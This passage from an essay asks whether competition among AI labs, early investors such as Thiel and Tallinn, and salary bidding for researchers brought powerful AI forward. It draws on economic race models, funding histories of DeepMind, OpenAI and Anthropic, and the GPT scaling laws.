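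In another invented example, a lab's success rate rises with the square root of its spending, and the lab discounts the future at 5% a year. The prize is just large enough that a lab on its own would choose a success rate of 5% a year and wait 20 years on average. Now suppose an identical second lab appears. Under Loury's assumption, each lab lowers its rate to about 4.7%, and the average wait falls to 10.7 years. Under Lee and Wilde's, each lab raises its rate to about 5.9%, and the average wait falls to 8.5 years. The second lab therefore shortens the wait by about ten years, while the choice between the two assumptions changes it by about two.

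AI labs have both kinds of cost. Salaries and rented compute are running costs, while a data centre is a large up-front cost. But a lab can decide to build another data centre in response to a rival, so Lee and Wilde's assumption is probably closer to the truth.

In both models, a lab that has been working for ten years is no closer to success than one that opened yesterday. This describes AI poorly, because AI labs accumulate hardware, software and experienced staff. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006), a survey of the economics of competition and innovation, describes models in which past work counts. In some, firms compete aggressively while they are level, but a firm that falls far enough behind might as well give up, and the leader can ignore it. A newcomer that starts far behind then has no effect on the leader's pace. In others, the leader relies on its past work and makes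 less effort, while the follower spends heavily to catch up.

Musk wrote in 2018 that OpenAI had a 0% chance of being relevant next to Google, which would make it a newcomer that a leader can ignore. If Google's managers agreed, they had little reason to hurry because of OpenAI at that point.

Gilbert also explains why a newcomer might try harder than an established company. A monopolist that invents something better loses the profits from its old product, so it gains less from the invention than a newcomer with no old product. Google had a very profitable search engine in 2015, and OpenAI had nothing to sell. However, a monopolist may outspend a newcomer to keep its monopoly.

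Gilbert concludes that economists have many models of competition and innovation, with different predictions, and need to know which one suits which market. Even within one familiar model of a research race, Delbono and Lambertini could make the industry's total effort rise, fall, or rise and then fall as the number of firms grew. So the common assumption that competition always speeds up research is too strong. But in most of these models, a newcomer brings the expected date forward if it adds its own money and people and doesn't scare its rivals into giving up.

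### "Racing to the precipice"

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known model of an AI race. The model is about how much care rival teams would take if each wanted to build the first powerful AI, not whether a second competitor would bring the date forward.

Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins, so a team can make up for a lack of skill by skipping precautions. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

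A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the hostility between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anybody's skill, including its own. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *µ*, and winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the reduction only makes its own AI more dangerous. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens when *s* × *e*/*µ* = 1/*n*. This gives *s* = *µ*/(*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own choice alone.

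With two teams, *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. The formulas for all the cases give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 1:

| Teams | Hostility (*e*) | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own skill | Everybody knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
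| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Nobody knows what *µ* or *e* would be for real AI labs, so these numbers aren't forecasts. In all three information columns, a disaster is more likely with five teams than with two, and more likely with hostility of 1 than of 0.5. Surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nobody's skill, including their own. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind will cut back on safety to stay ahead. When everybody's skill is public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, so a narrow lead leaves very little room for caution.

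But adding teams can lower the chance of disaster if skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own skill, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took big risks. With *µ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%.

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong and colleagues, models how much care teams take in building AI, but not when AI arrives. Some team always builds it, and the formulas are the same whether that takes five years or fifty. The teams' scores determine only who wins, so the model doesn't show that teams that skip precautions finish sooner. The paper supports the claim that an extra competitor can make AI more dangerous, but it is no evidence that one makes AI arrive earlier.

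In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reader objected that teams would need at least some kinds of safety for their AI to be effective in the real world. If so, skipping precautions wouldn't always help a team win. The objection is stronger for everyday failures, such as a system that ignores its instructions, than for dangers that appear only once a system is very powerful.

Armstrong and colleagues also assumed that teams calculate their best choices. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) instead had people choose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race. Participants who fell behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. That fits the weak team that gambles, although the participants had much less at stake than a company does.

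### When racing changes the winner but not the date

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models a race between two countries, although much of the reasoning applies to two companies. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to build AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger. Countries moving at the same pace have equal chances of winning, but a country that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates has a lower chance, *x*.

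The outcome depends on whether (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) is larger than *c*. The left side is what a country expects to gain, before subtracting *c*, by accelerating while its rival doesn't. With the invented values *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.3, that gain is 16. If *c* is 10, two countries at the baseline would expect 60 each, but either could raise its expected payoff to 66 by accelerating alone, which would leave the other with 34. Both therefore accelerate and expect 50 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off.

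If *c* is 25 instead, accelerating alone yields only 51, and neither country wants to abandon the baseline. But if both are already accelerating, neither wants to slow down alone, because it would receive 19 instead of 35. Trust matters a great deal here because each side will hold back only if it expects the other to do so.

The report also includes a version of the model that runs over many rounds. In each round, AGI arrives with a fixed probability, whatever pace the countries choose. If that probability is 10%, AGI takes ten rounds on average with or without a race. "Accelerated" development therefore changes who wins and how dangerous the result is, but not when AGI arrives. Abraham and colleagues list the fixed probability among their model's limitations. Because of it, the model can't support the claim that racing brings AGI closer.

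### Models with a choice of speed

A model by Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, does let developers change the date. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* covers the final stretch of AI development, from systems that automate machine-learning engineering to systems that surpass human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs finish this stretch in 18 months, but they would take 69 months under a common rule that served their joint interests.

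The difference arises because each lab wants to arrive before the others and bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. Adding labs strengthens both incentives, so each lab puts more effort into research, as long as the total danger at a given level of effort doesn't grow with the number of labs. If each new lab brings its own danger, the labs may put less effort into research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

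The gap of 51 months compares racing with an agreement among all three labs, so it does not measure the speed-up caused by an extra competitor. The 18 months are also an assumption, which Gan took from a published scenario. The agreement is extremely strict. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, a 69-month path means cutting the share of compute that goes to capability research from half to less than a thousandth.

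Smaller changes in effort have much less effect. If the labs cut that share from 50% to 25%, they would take 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is short because, in the model, compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do, so a lab that slows down soon has better hardware to work with. This helps the founders' defenders, since it suggests that when hardware is improving quickly, a frightened rival's extra effort doesn't bring the date forward by much. But if competition persuades investors to pay for the data centres, Gan's model leaves out one of the main ways a new lab could speed AI up.

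In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change how fast they develop AI at any time, while safety research advances at a steady pace. Once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. They race if the risk is low, but if it is high, racing isn't stable and they hold back out of self-interest. At risk levels in between, either outcome can sustain itself. Holding back becomes harder if firms can hide their progress for a while, because a firm can then build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

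This result is puzzling because most of the founders said the risk was high. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms that both believe this should be able to restrain each other. One possible explanation is that the founders disagreed about the risk. Musk said that Page dismissed it, and a firm gains little from holding back if its rival sees nothing to fear. Another is that the danger seemed distant in 2015, when no system was anywhere near the point at which the firms in the model start to worry.

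### How well do the assumptions fit AI?

In many of these models, only the winner gets a prize. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a strictly winner-takes-all race, in which the prospect of coming second makes waiting less valuable even though a catastrophe would hurt everyone. So far, AI hasn't been winner-takes-all. OpenAI released ChatGPT first, Anthropic later overtook it, and several companies now sell models of roughly similar quality. Gilbert notes that when inventors can't keep an invention to themselves, each additional competitor tends to reduce what the others can earn from it, so competition can discourage research.

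But developers can race for a single prize that doesn't exist, as long as they believe in it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats whether the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage as a key issue, and warns that such worries could push otherwise responsible people to cut corners. Musk believed in a single prize in 2016, when he feared that DeepMind would create "one mind to rule the world". No permanent winner had emerged by 2026, but that doesn't show that he had no reason to race in 2016, or that the first AGI won't produce one.

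Patent races also have a finish line, since everybody can tell when somebody has found the invention. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, acknowledge that the AI race has no fixed end point and that a bigger lead may bring bigger rewards. They argue that in such a race the side already ahead has the strongest reason to keep going, while evenly matched rivals should prefer a truce. They compare this to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. Two runners at the starting line would do well to call it off. This conflicts with the models in Gilbert's survey in which evenly matched rivals compete hardest, but the rivals in those models can't agree to stop, and OpenAI and DeepMind never found a way to do so either.

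The simple formula assumes that labs succeed or fail independently, which is clearly false of AI labs, since they use the same kinds of chips and for years read each other's papers. Suppose no lab could build AGI until hardware fell to a certain price, which would take ten years, and one lab would then need another year on average. A second identical lab would bring the date forward by only six months, instead of the ten years in the first example. This is the strongest version of the claim that AI was going to arrive at about the same time anyway, and it holds only if progress is limited by hardware rather than by ideas or willingness to spend.

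A newcomer can bring the date forward more if it publishes its methods. If the second lab in the first example published methods that raised its rival's success rate from 5% to 6%, the combined rate would be 11% and the average wait about nine years instead of ten. But Gan finds that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, they would all slow down to the coordinated pace, since no lab could get ahead of the rest. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more information increases the danger, but the teams learn only how skilled their rivals are, not how to copy them. Real publication falls between these cases. Gan points out that labs publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read what they release. This partial openness gives competitors useful methods without removing the reason to race.

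### The case for more competitors

Fewer teams will usually look better in a model that measures only disasters. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, and in their model a single team would choose complete safety because it has no rival to beat. But their model counts any working AI as a success, even if its owner uses it to seize power. Sutskever and Brockman feared that outcome when they warned Musk about an "AGI dictatorship". Goldstein and Salib, writing about the United States and China, want both countries to get transformative AI at around the same time, because a sudden lead would upset the balance of power. But they propose a joint lab, which supports sharing the technology more than founding a rival.

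Competition might also reward safety. Customers may avoid a product that fails or embarrasses them, and Abraham and colleagues mention that accidents from hasty development might provoke a public backlash and make a careless developer lose its lead. These incentives offer little protection against a disaster that leaves no one alive to respond.

*Two simple points* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues that more firms very often mean faster innovation, and that the more competitive a market is, the more likely a "conscientious" firm is to be only slightly better than its competitors. If both points hold for AI, someone who enters a crowded field to be the careful one should expect to speed up AI more than they make it safer. The second point is weaker where customers can recognise a safer product and will pay extra for it.

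## Early investors and the bidding for researchers

Worried investors helped start DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Whether they brought AGI forward depends on who else would have funded the companies, and the answer looks very different for DeepMind in 2010 than for Anthropic in 2021.

### DeepMind and Peter Thiel

In 2010 AI programs couldn't recognise a photo of a cat, and most people thought it was "nuts" to start a company to build AGI, as Mallaby told the podcaster Tim Ferriss in *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*. DeepMind had no business plan, and few venture capitalists would consider investing in it, according to *Two great recent startup stories* (2025). Before Thiel, the closest Hassabis came to finding a real investor was David Gammon, an eccentric financier who thought building AGI was a way of finding "God's algorithm".

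Yudkowsky helped Hassabis reach Thiel. Hassabis met Thiel at an annual AI conference that Yudkowsky hosted and Thiel paid for, according to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people. Another *Book review* of Mallaby's biography adds that Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky there, and that Yudkowsky then introduced both men to Thiel. Hassabis had spent a year preparing. At a party at Thiel's house, he talked about the tension between the bishop and the knight in chess because he knew Thiel loved the game, and Thiel agreed to meet all three founders the next day (Business Insider, *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion*, 2023).

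Hassabis had prepared for a year to meet Thiel and would probably have found another way to do so, so Yudkowsky's introduction may have saved him only a few months. Thiel's investment would have been harder to replace. Even at his own firm, Founders Fund, the decision depended heavily on one partner, Luke Nosek, who was so keen that he promised to fly to London for board meetings. The other partners thought London was a bizarre place for a technology company. Founders Fund got half of DeepMind for about $2 million.

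DeepMind raised £2 million in February 2011, £15 million about a year later and £25 million in 2013. Tallinn didn't invest in the first round, but his fund joined the second and third, and he ended up with about 1% of the company. When Google bought DeepMind, Musk held about 3% and Founders Fund about 27%, more than any one of the founders, based on the share register reported in Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*.

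The third round suggests that Thiel's money was irreplaceable for only a short time. By then his partners were asking Hassabis what the product would be. Founders Fund had promised to lead the round but backed out of leading it at the last minute, as Mallaby told Ferriss, and put in a smaller amount. DeepMind still raised more than in the first two rounds together. Within a year Facebook was offering more than Google to buy the company. So if Thiel had said no in 2010, Hassabis could probably have found money in 2012 or 2013, once deep learning had become fashionable. That would have delayed DeepMind by two or three years, but AGI by less, because Google Brain started in 2011 without help from DeepMind's investors.

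The early investors' £42 million was also small compared with later spending. DeepMind spent £44.3 million on staff in 2015 alone, and Mallaby estimates that Google put close to $10 billion into DeepMind's research over the decade after the sale.

Musk's investment in DeepMind may have mattered most because he bragged about it. According to the *Book review* that describes Hassabis's hopes for a single team, Musk bragged to Larry Page, which may have helped prompt Google to buy DeepMind. If so, Musk helped Google find its best AI lab before he founded OpenAI to stop Google from controlling AGI. But Facebook had noticed DeepMind too, so Google would probably have heard of it soon anyway.

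### OpenAI's donors

In 2015 Altman texted Musk to ask for $30 million over five years, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk wanted to talk about governance first, because he didn't want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. He eventually gave $38 million, most of it in the first few years.

OpenAI says it received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024, *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans*), so Musk supplied roughly 30% of the donations. If the others had given just as much without him, OpenAI would still have come close to the $100 million that Altman and Brockman first planned to raise. Companies were also willing to help. In September 2016 Altman sent Musk draft terms under which Microsoft would provide $60 million of compute for $10 million,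 a discount larger than Musk's total cash donations.

It is much less clear that the other donors would have given as much, or that the researchers would have come, without Musk's name. On the day of the launch he offered to telephone any hesitant recruit, and he told Altman that OpenAI was his "absolute top priority". Another donor could have provided his share of the money, but very few could have influenced recruits as much with a phone call.

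In 2017, Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, promised OpenAI $30 million over three years. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, which would give it some influence over how OpenAI handled safety and governance, rather than from the money itself. This reasoning only works if OpenAI could easily have raised the money elsewhere. In that case, Open Philanthropy would have gained a board seat while doing little to speed up OpenAI's research.

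Critics say the grant also kept OpenAI afloat after Musk left and reassured safety researchers who had been sceptical of the company. The first claim is probably exaggerated. If OpenAI included the whole grant in its total, it was a third or less of what donors other than Musk gave, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. The second is more convincing, because a donor known for caring about AI risk could offer reassurance that an ordinary donor couldn't. Karnofsky was also poorly placed to judge the company impartially. He was sharing a house with Dario and Daniela Amodei at the time, and he later married Daniela.

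The influence was worth less than Open Philanthropy had hoped. Karnofsky had left the board by November 2023, when the directors dismissed Altman. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, soon changed his mind, and Altman returned.

### Anthropic's first investors

By 2021, Dario Amodei and his colleagues had built GPT-3, so investors could see what a large language model could do. Tallinn led Anthropic's first round of $124 million, and Moskovitz, whom Karnofsky had advised to invest, also took part. Investors valued the company at about $1 billion. About a year later, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX bought $500 million of non-voting shares. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was then a well-known effective altruist.

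In a 2025 exchange on LessWrong, Tallinn defended his role. He said people often ask why he invests in AI if he is worried about it, wrongly implying that AI would have come much more slowly without him. He thinks prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money. If he had declined, he thinks venture capitalists would most likely have funded Anthropic from the start, as they did several other companies founded by people who had left OpenAI, and perhaps at a better price for the founders. He believes Anthropic came to him because its founders didn't want investors who cared mainly about profit to have much say in their early strategy.

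He is probably right about the first round. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also invested early, and he was not an AI pessimist looking for a careful lab. In the same exchange, a critic who had accused Anthropic's founders of speeding up AI conceded that the company could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars from venture capitalists in 2021.

But FTX invested $500 million, which was more than "a few hundred million" and four times the whole first round. The money also came before ChatGPT had shown that language models could attract a mass market. Without it, Anthropic might have had to raise a smaller sum, train smaller models and wait until 2023, when venture capitalists were eager. So FTX's investment is the early money most likely to have sped Anthropic up, by up to a year or so. Critics have concentrated on Tallinn, perhaps because he can still respond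 to them and FTX collapsed in November 2022.

Tallinn's explanation of why the founders preferred him also weakens his defence slightly. If venture capitalists would have pushed Anthropic towards profit earlier, his money wasn't a perfect substitute for theirs. That may count in his favour, because a company under more commercial pressure might have released products sooner. But it also means that investors like him changed what kind of company Anthropic was, even if they didn't change whether it existed.

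### Do the returns justify the investment?

The other half of Tallinn's defence is that he gives much of his money to AI safety, so he can give more when his investments do well. He also thinks that money is needed most if AI advances quickly, which is when shares in AI companies gain the most. The shares therefore work as a hedge.

Tallinn's Anthropic shares could pay for a lot of AI safety work. Grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the main channels for his giving, rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, and he said that about half of his philanthropy wasn't included there. By May 2026 Anthropic was valued at $965 billion. Shares from the first round would have grown several hundredfold in value, even after later rounds reduced each early investor's percentage. If a venture capitalist had bought Tallinn's shares instead, Anthropic would have raised the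 same amount, but there would have been much less money for AI safety.

The hedge may fail when it's most needed. Tallinn admitted that he can't easily sell shares in private companies, and that his policy of investing and then giving away the proceeds doesn't work well if AGI comes very soon. Money that arrives after AGI can't pay for research that was needed beforehand. He also granted that it's hard to tell whether the companies' safety efforts outweighed the extra competition.

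A second problem is that large profits can affect judgment. An investor who publicly calls a company dangerous, or campaigns for a law that would reduce its value, may lose a fortune. Founders can also leave a critical investor out of future rounds. One participant in the discussion replied that investors could still state their concerns openly, since their stakes were too small to matter to the founders. That is possible, but it gets harder as the shares rise in value, and by 2026 they were extremely valuable.

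### The value of a trusted name

Wei Dai, a cryptographer and longtime writer on AI risk, turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first round. He didn't want to signal that starting another AI lab was a good idea, or that its leaders were likely to be careful enough. Amodei's thinking, as Dai understood it from a private document about scaling up AI, hadn't reassured him. He also wanted to avoid becoming biased in the company's favour.

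Anthropic had invited investment from a number of effective altruists and other people known for worrying about AI, and Dai suspected that it wanted their implicit endorsement. A kinder explanation he considered was that Anthropic might want them to hold it to account. But investors like him would have put their money into a separate vehicle whose manager would cast all the votes, and Dai didn't know the manager as someone especially worried about AI. Anthropic said that start-ups commonly use such vehicles. Dai accepted this but wasn't reassured, because Anthropic could have chosen an arrangement that let each investor vote.

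Other critics in the 2025 exchange thought the endorsement mattered more than the money. They argued that much of Anthropic's early staff joined because people who cared about safety seemed to approve of the company, and that it would have been worth far less without them. Tallinn replied that it was plausible but unclear that investors who shared the founders' concerns had helped with early recruiting.

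This is the best argument against Tallinn's defence, because it holds even if venture capitalists would have provided all the money. OpenAI's early recruits accepted lower pay to work for an organisation they believed in, which supports the argument. Still, Amodei and several co-founders had worked on safety themselves, and former colleagues could judge them without knowing who the investors were. Nobody has published a survey of why Anthropic's first employees joined, so we can only guess how large the effect was.

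Dai's refusal doesn't seem to have slowed Anthropic down. The company raised the money without him, and he didn't mention his reasons in public until 2023, too late to influence its first hires.

### One investor or all of them?

Tallinn accepted as fair the criticism that perhaps he should judge the policy that investors like him follow, rather than just his own investment. He connected this to functional decision theory, under which a person should choose as if also choosing for everyone who reasons the same way.

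If five worried investors each consider refusing to fund a lab, each may be right that the others would make up the missing money, but if all five refuse, the founders have to raise the whole round elsewhere. The same problem arose with five labs, whose founders could each say that the other four would build AI anyway.

Dai rejects this argument, although his own refusal prompted Tallinn to raise it. He thinks people reason too differently for one person's choice to determine much about anyone else's, and he relies on common-sense ethics and ordinary game theory instead. He may be right about the decision theory, but the critics don't need it, because the five investors can talk to one another, or a respected one can persuade the others. In 2021 they largely knew each other, and a public agreement not to fund a new AGI company was at least conceivable.

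The policy argument makes the group of worried investors larger, but even a refusal by all of them would have achieved little if everyone else was ready to invest. Suppose that in 2010 there was an 80% chance that refusal by the whole group would have delayed DeepMind by two years, which gives an expected delay of 1.6 years. If in 2021 there was a 20% chance of delaying Anthropic's start by one year, the expected delay is 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. These probabilities are invented, and the delays are to companies rather than to AI, but an eightfold difference seems about right. Although Tallinn is the one who gets asked about speeding up AI, his investment in Anthropic is much harder to blame for it than Thiel's in DeepMind.

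### What the labs paid for researchers

OpenAI made its first formal offers in November 2015, with a salary of $175,000. On the morning of the launch, 11 December, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day to try to kill it. He said DeepMind's people were "literally cornering people" at the field's main conference, and he proposed raising everybody's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

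OpenAI chose a rise of $100,000, or 57%. Brockman later said it gave the rise the day after the launch and asked each member of the founding team to promise personally to ignore all counteroffers. Altman had heard about DeepMind's offers second-hand, and their sizes aren't known, but OpenAI raised salaries in response to the rumour before any researcher had left.

In February 2016 Brockman sent Musk a list of what the competition paid, which is in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*:

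| Who | Pay or offer, per year |
|---|---|
| John Schulman, offer from DeepMind | $250,000 in total; he thought he could easily get $300,000 |
| Wojciech Zaremba, offer from Facebook's AI lab | About $1.25 million, spoken but never put in a letter |
| Andrew Tulloch, at Facebook | $800,000, much of it in shares |
| Ian Goodfellow, at Google | $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in shares |
| Candidates approached by Apple | $550,000 in cash, presumably with shares on top |
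| OpenAI's founding team | $275,000, plus a small share in Y Combinator's start-ups |
| OpenAI's new recruits | $175,000, plus a bonus of about $125,000 |

OpenAI paid less than its competitors, so these figures don't simply show that its arrival drove up pay. Brockman wrote that Tulloch was "very close to saying yes" but worried about taking such a large pay cut. Brockman also feared that OpenAI had lost an intern because Google paid about $11,000 a month and OpenAI paid $9,000.

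Pay had also been rising since the bidding war of 2012, which was one reason DeepMind needed so much money before its sale to Google. DeepMind spent £44.3 million on staff in 2015, almost all of it for work done before OpenAI launched. OpenAI added one more bidder to a market where competition for researchers was already intense.

But OpenAI also pushed pay up. Brockman expected Google to "fight for" Goodfellow, and he asked Musk whether OpenAI should match Google's counteroffer. "Let's go higher," Musk answered, adding that OpenAI could revisit existing staff's pay if necessary. Each new lab gives researchers another offer to show their current employer, which may then have to pay more to keep them.

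Higher pay doesn't by itself produce more research. A budget of $10 million a year pays the salaries of 57 researchers at $175,000 each, or 36 at $275,000. If labs had fixed budgets, bidding against each other would have slowed them down, because the same money would have hired fewer people. Bidding could speed AI up only if the labs found more money, which they did, or if the higher pay drew more people into the field.

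### New people or the same ones?

Many of OpenAI's first researchers would have worked on AI anyway. Sutskever came from Google, Schulman had an offer from DeepMind and Zaremba had one from Facebook. Goodfellow joined OpenAI in 2016 and returned to Google about a year later. In cases like these, OpenAI mostly moved people from one lab to another, and the effect on the date of AGI depends on whether they did better or faster work there. They may have, since a small lab focused only on AGI could let them choose more ambitious projects than Facebook would. But that effect is much smaller than the effect of doubling the number of researchers.

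OpenAI did bring in some people from outside the field. Brockman had been an engineer at Stripe, a payments company, and later organised much of the work. Musk also told the new team to pay attention to brilliant people who hadn't finished a graduate or even an undergraduate degree: "Better to have them join before they achieve a breakthrough". A student hired two years early gives the field two extra years of full-time work, but no more than that if the student would otherwise have joined Google after graduating.

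High pay probably drew more people into machine learning than any single lab's recruiting did. A student who read in 2016 about researchers earning $800,000 had a good reason to choose the field over physics or finance. Since a doctorate takes about five years, most students who made that choice would have reached the labs around 2021. OpenAI was only partly responsible for this effect, because Facebook and Google were paying more.

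There is a stronger case that DeepMind added people rather than moved them. *Two great recent startup stories* reports that Hassabis thought Europe had a lot of underused academic talent and refused to move to California partly so that he could recruit it. When DeepMind began, its researchers had few other places to work full-time on AGI. They could have stayed at universities, but with less money and computing power, and with papers and teaching to worry about. DeepMind grew from fewer than 100 people at the time of the sale to more than 500 about three years later.

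The careful founders may also have recruited people nobody else could have hired. Altman reported that OpenAI's first staff weren't worried by DeepMind's offers because DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. Some people who worried about AI would have refused to build it at Google for any salary, but agreed to build it at a non-profit that promised to be careful, or later at Anthropic. They might otherwise have done safety research at a university or worked in a different field. If there were many such people, the founders' good intentions sped up AI in a way an ordinary profit-seeking company couldn't have.

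## Scaling up language models, and how fast others followed

Between 2018 and 2020, OpenAI built three language models, GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3. These models are better evidence that OpenAI changed the field than its hiring is, because a company can recruit well and spend heavily without changing what its rivals do. After GPT-3, several rivals built very similar models. OpenAI sped them up if it caused them to do this earlier than they otherwise would have.

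### From GPT-1 to GPT-3

All three models use the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. OpenAI mainly changed the size. In the table, parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network, and one petaflop/s-day is the work a computer does in a day at a million billion calculations per second.

| Model | Announced | Parameters | Training text | Compute (petaflop/s-days) |
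|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | About 100 million | About 7,000 books | About 1 |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 40 gigabytes | Not published |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 570 gigabytes of filtered web pages, plus books and Wikipedia | About 3,600 |

Training a language model takes about six calculations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, so the total is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³ calculations. A computer doing a million billion calculations per second would need about ten years to finish them.

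*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described the method behind GPT-3 as a "relatively straightforward scaling up" of the one behind GPT-2. Earlier language models usually needed further training on thousands of labelled examples to do well at a new task. With GPT-3, a user could instead type in a few examples, such as English sentences with their French translations, and the model would continue the pattern.

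GPT-3 correctly answered 64.3% of the questions on a trivia test with no examples and 71.2% with several, which matched the best systems trained specially for that test. When given examples, it correctly supplied the last word of a passage 86.4% of the time, compared with the previous record of 68%. It did worse on a set of factual questions called Natural Questions, scoring 29.9% against 36.6% for a much smaller Google model trained for the task.

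*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, records that participants found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came merely from a larger model and more data. Several expected performance to keep improving as models grew larger.

Other companies were also making language models bigger. After GPT-2, Nvidia built one with 8 billion parameters, Google one with 11 billion and Microsoft one with 17 billion. GPT-3 continued this trend, but OpenAI took a much bigger step than the others had, making it ten times the size of Microsoft's model.

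### The scaling law

A scaling law is a formula relating a model's prediction error to its size, its data and the compute used to train it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, published the best-known ones in January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper. They measured error as "loss", which is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. (Precisely, it is the average of the negative natural logarithm of that probability.) For a model with *N* parameters and plenty of training text, they found:

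*L*(*N*) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076

If *N* becomes ten times larger, the loss is multiplied by 10^−0.076, or 0.84. So a tenfold larger model has a loss 16% lower. Starting from a model the size of GPT-2, the formula gives:

| Parameters | Predicted loss | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 2.30 | 10% |
| 15 billion | 1.93 | 14% |
| 150 billion | 1.62 | 20% |

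These gains are small by most standards. Halving the loss would take a model about 9,000 times larger. Increasing compute helps even less, since ten times as much lowers the loss by about 11%. But the gains were steady over a huge range of scales, and details such as whether the network was deep or wide made little difference.

That steadiness made research more like an investment decision. Managers usually can't tell whether a new idea will work when they pay for it, but with a scaling law they can train a set of small, cheap models, fit a curve to the results and estimate how well a model 100 times larger will predict text before paying to train it. The largest models in the main experiments by Kaplan and colleagues had about 1.5 billion parameters, so GPT-3 tested the curve far beyond the data used to fit it. Brown and colleagues found that the trend continued over another hundredfold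 increase in compute, with only small deviations.

GPT-3 was expensive for a research project. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), a study by Ben Cottier of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, estimates that the compute for its final training run cost about $12 million, or $49 million including earlier experiments and failed attempts. OpenAI's researchers found that a bug had left some test questions in the training data, but they didn't retrain the model because it would have cost too much.

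The formula predicted a larger model's loss but not its abilities, so somebody still had to bet that a lower loss would make the model more useful. Other researchers had seen a small gain from doubling a model's size and concluded that adding ever more hardware and data was "not the path forward". Brown and colleagues responded with a gain of eight percentage points on the same test, before they gave GPT-3 any examples. After that, a rival with enough money could make the same bet with much less risk.

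Some of the advice in the 2020 paper was wrong. Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending extra compute mostly on larger models. They said a lab with ten times the compute should make its model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 DeepMind's researchers found that labs should increase model size and text about equally. Rethink Priorities estimates that following this advice would cut the compute needed to match GPT-3 by about two-thirds. So the 2020 paper led other labs towards wastefully large models, although it was right that more compute would reliably help.

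These results are no longer new, but students still learn the formulas. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) restates them and notes that each doubling of size or data lowers the loss by only a few percent. But the formulas describe what happens when developers enlarge a model and otherwise train it the same way, so they put no limit on what better methods can achieve. DeepMind's Chinchilla, a 2022 model with 70 billion parameters, did better than the company's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion. DeepMind used about the same compute for both but trained Chinchilla on far more text.

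### Who wanted larger models

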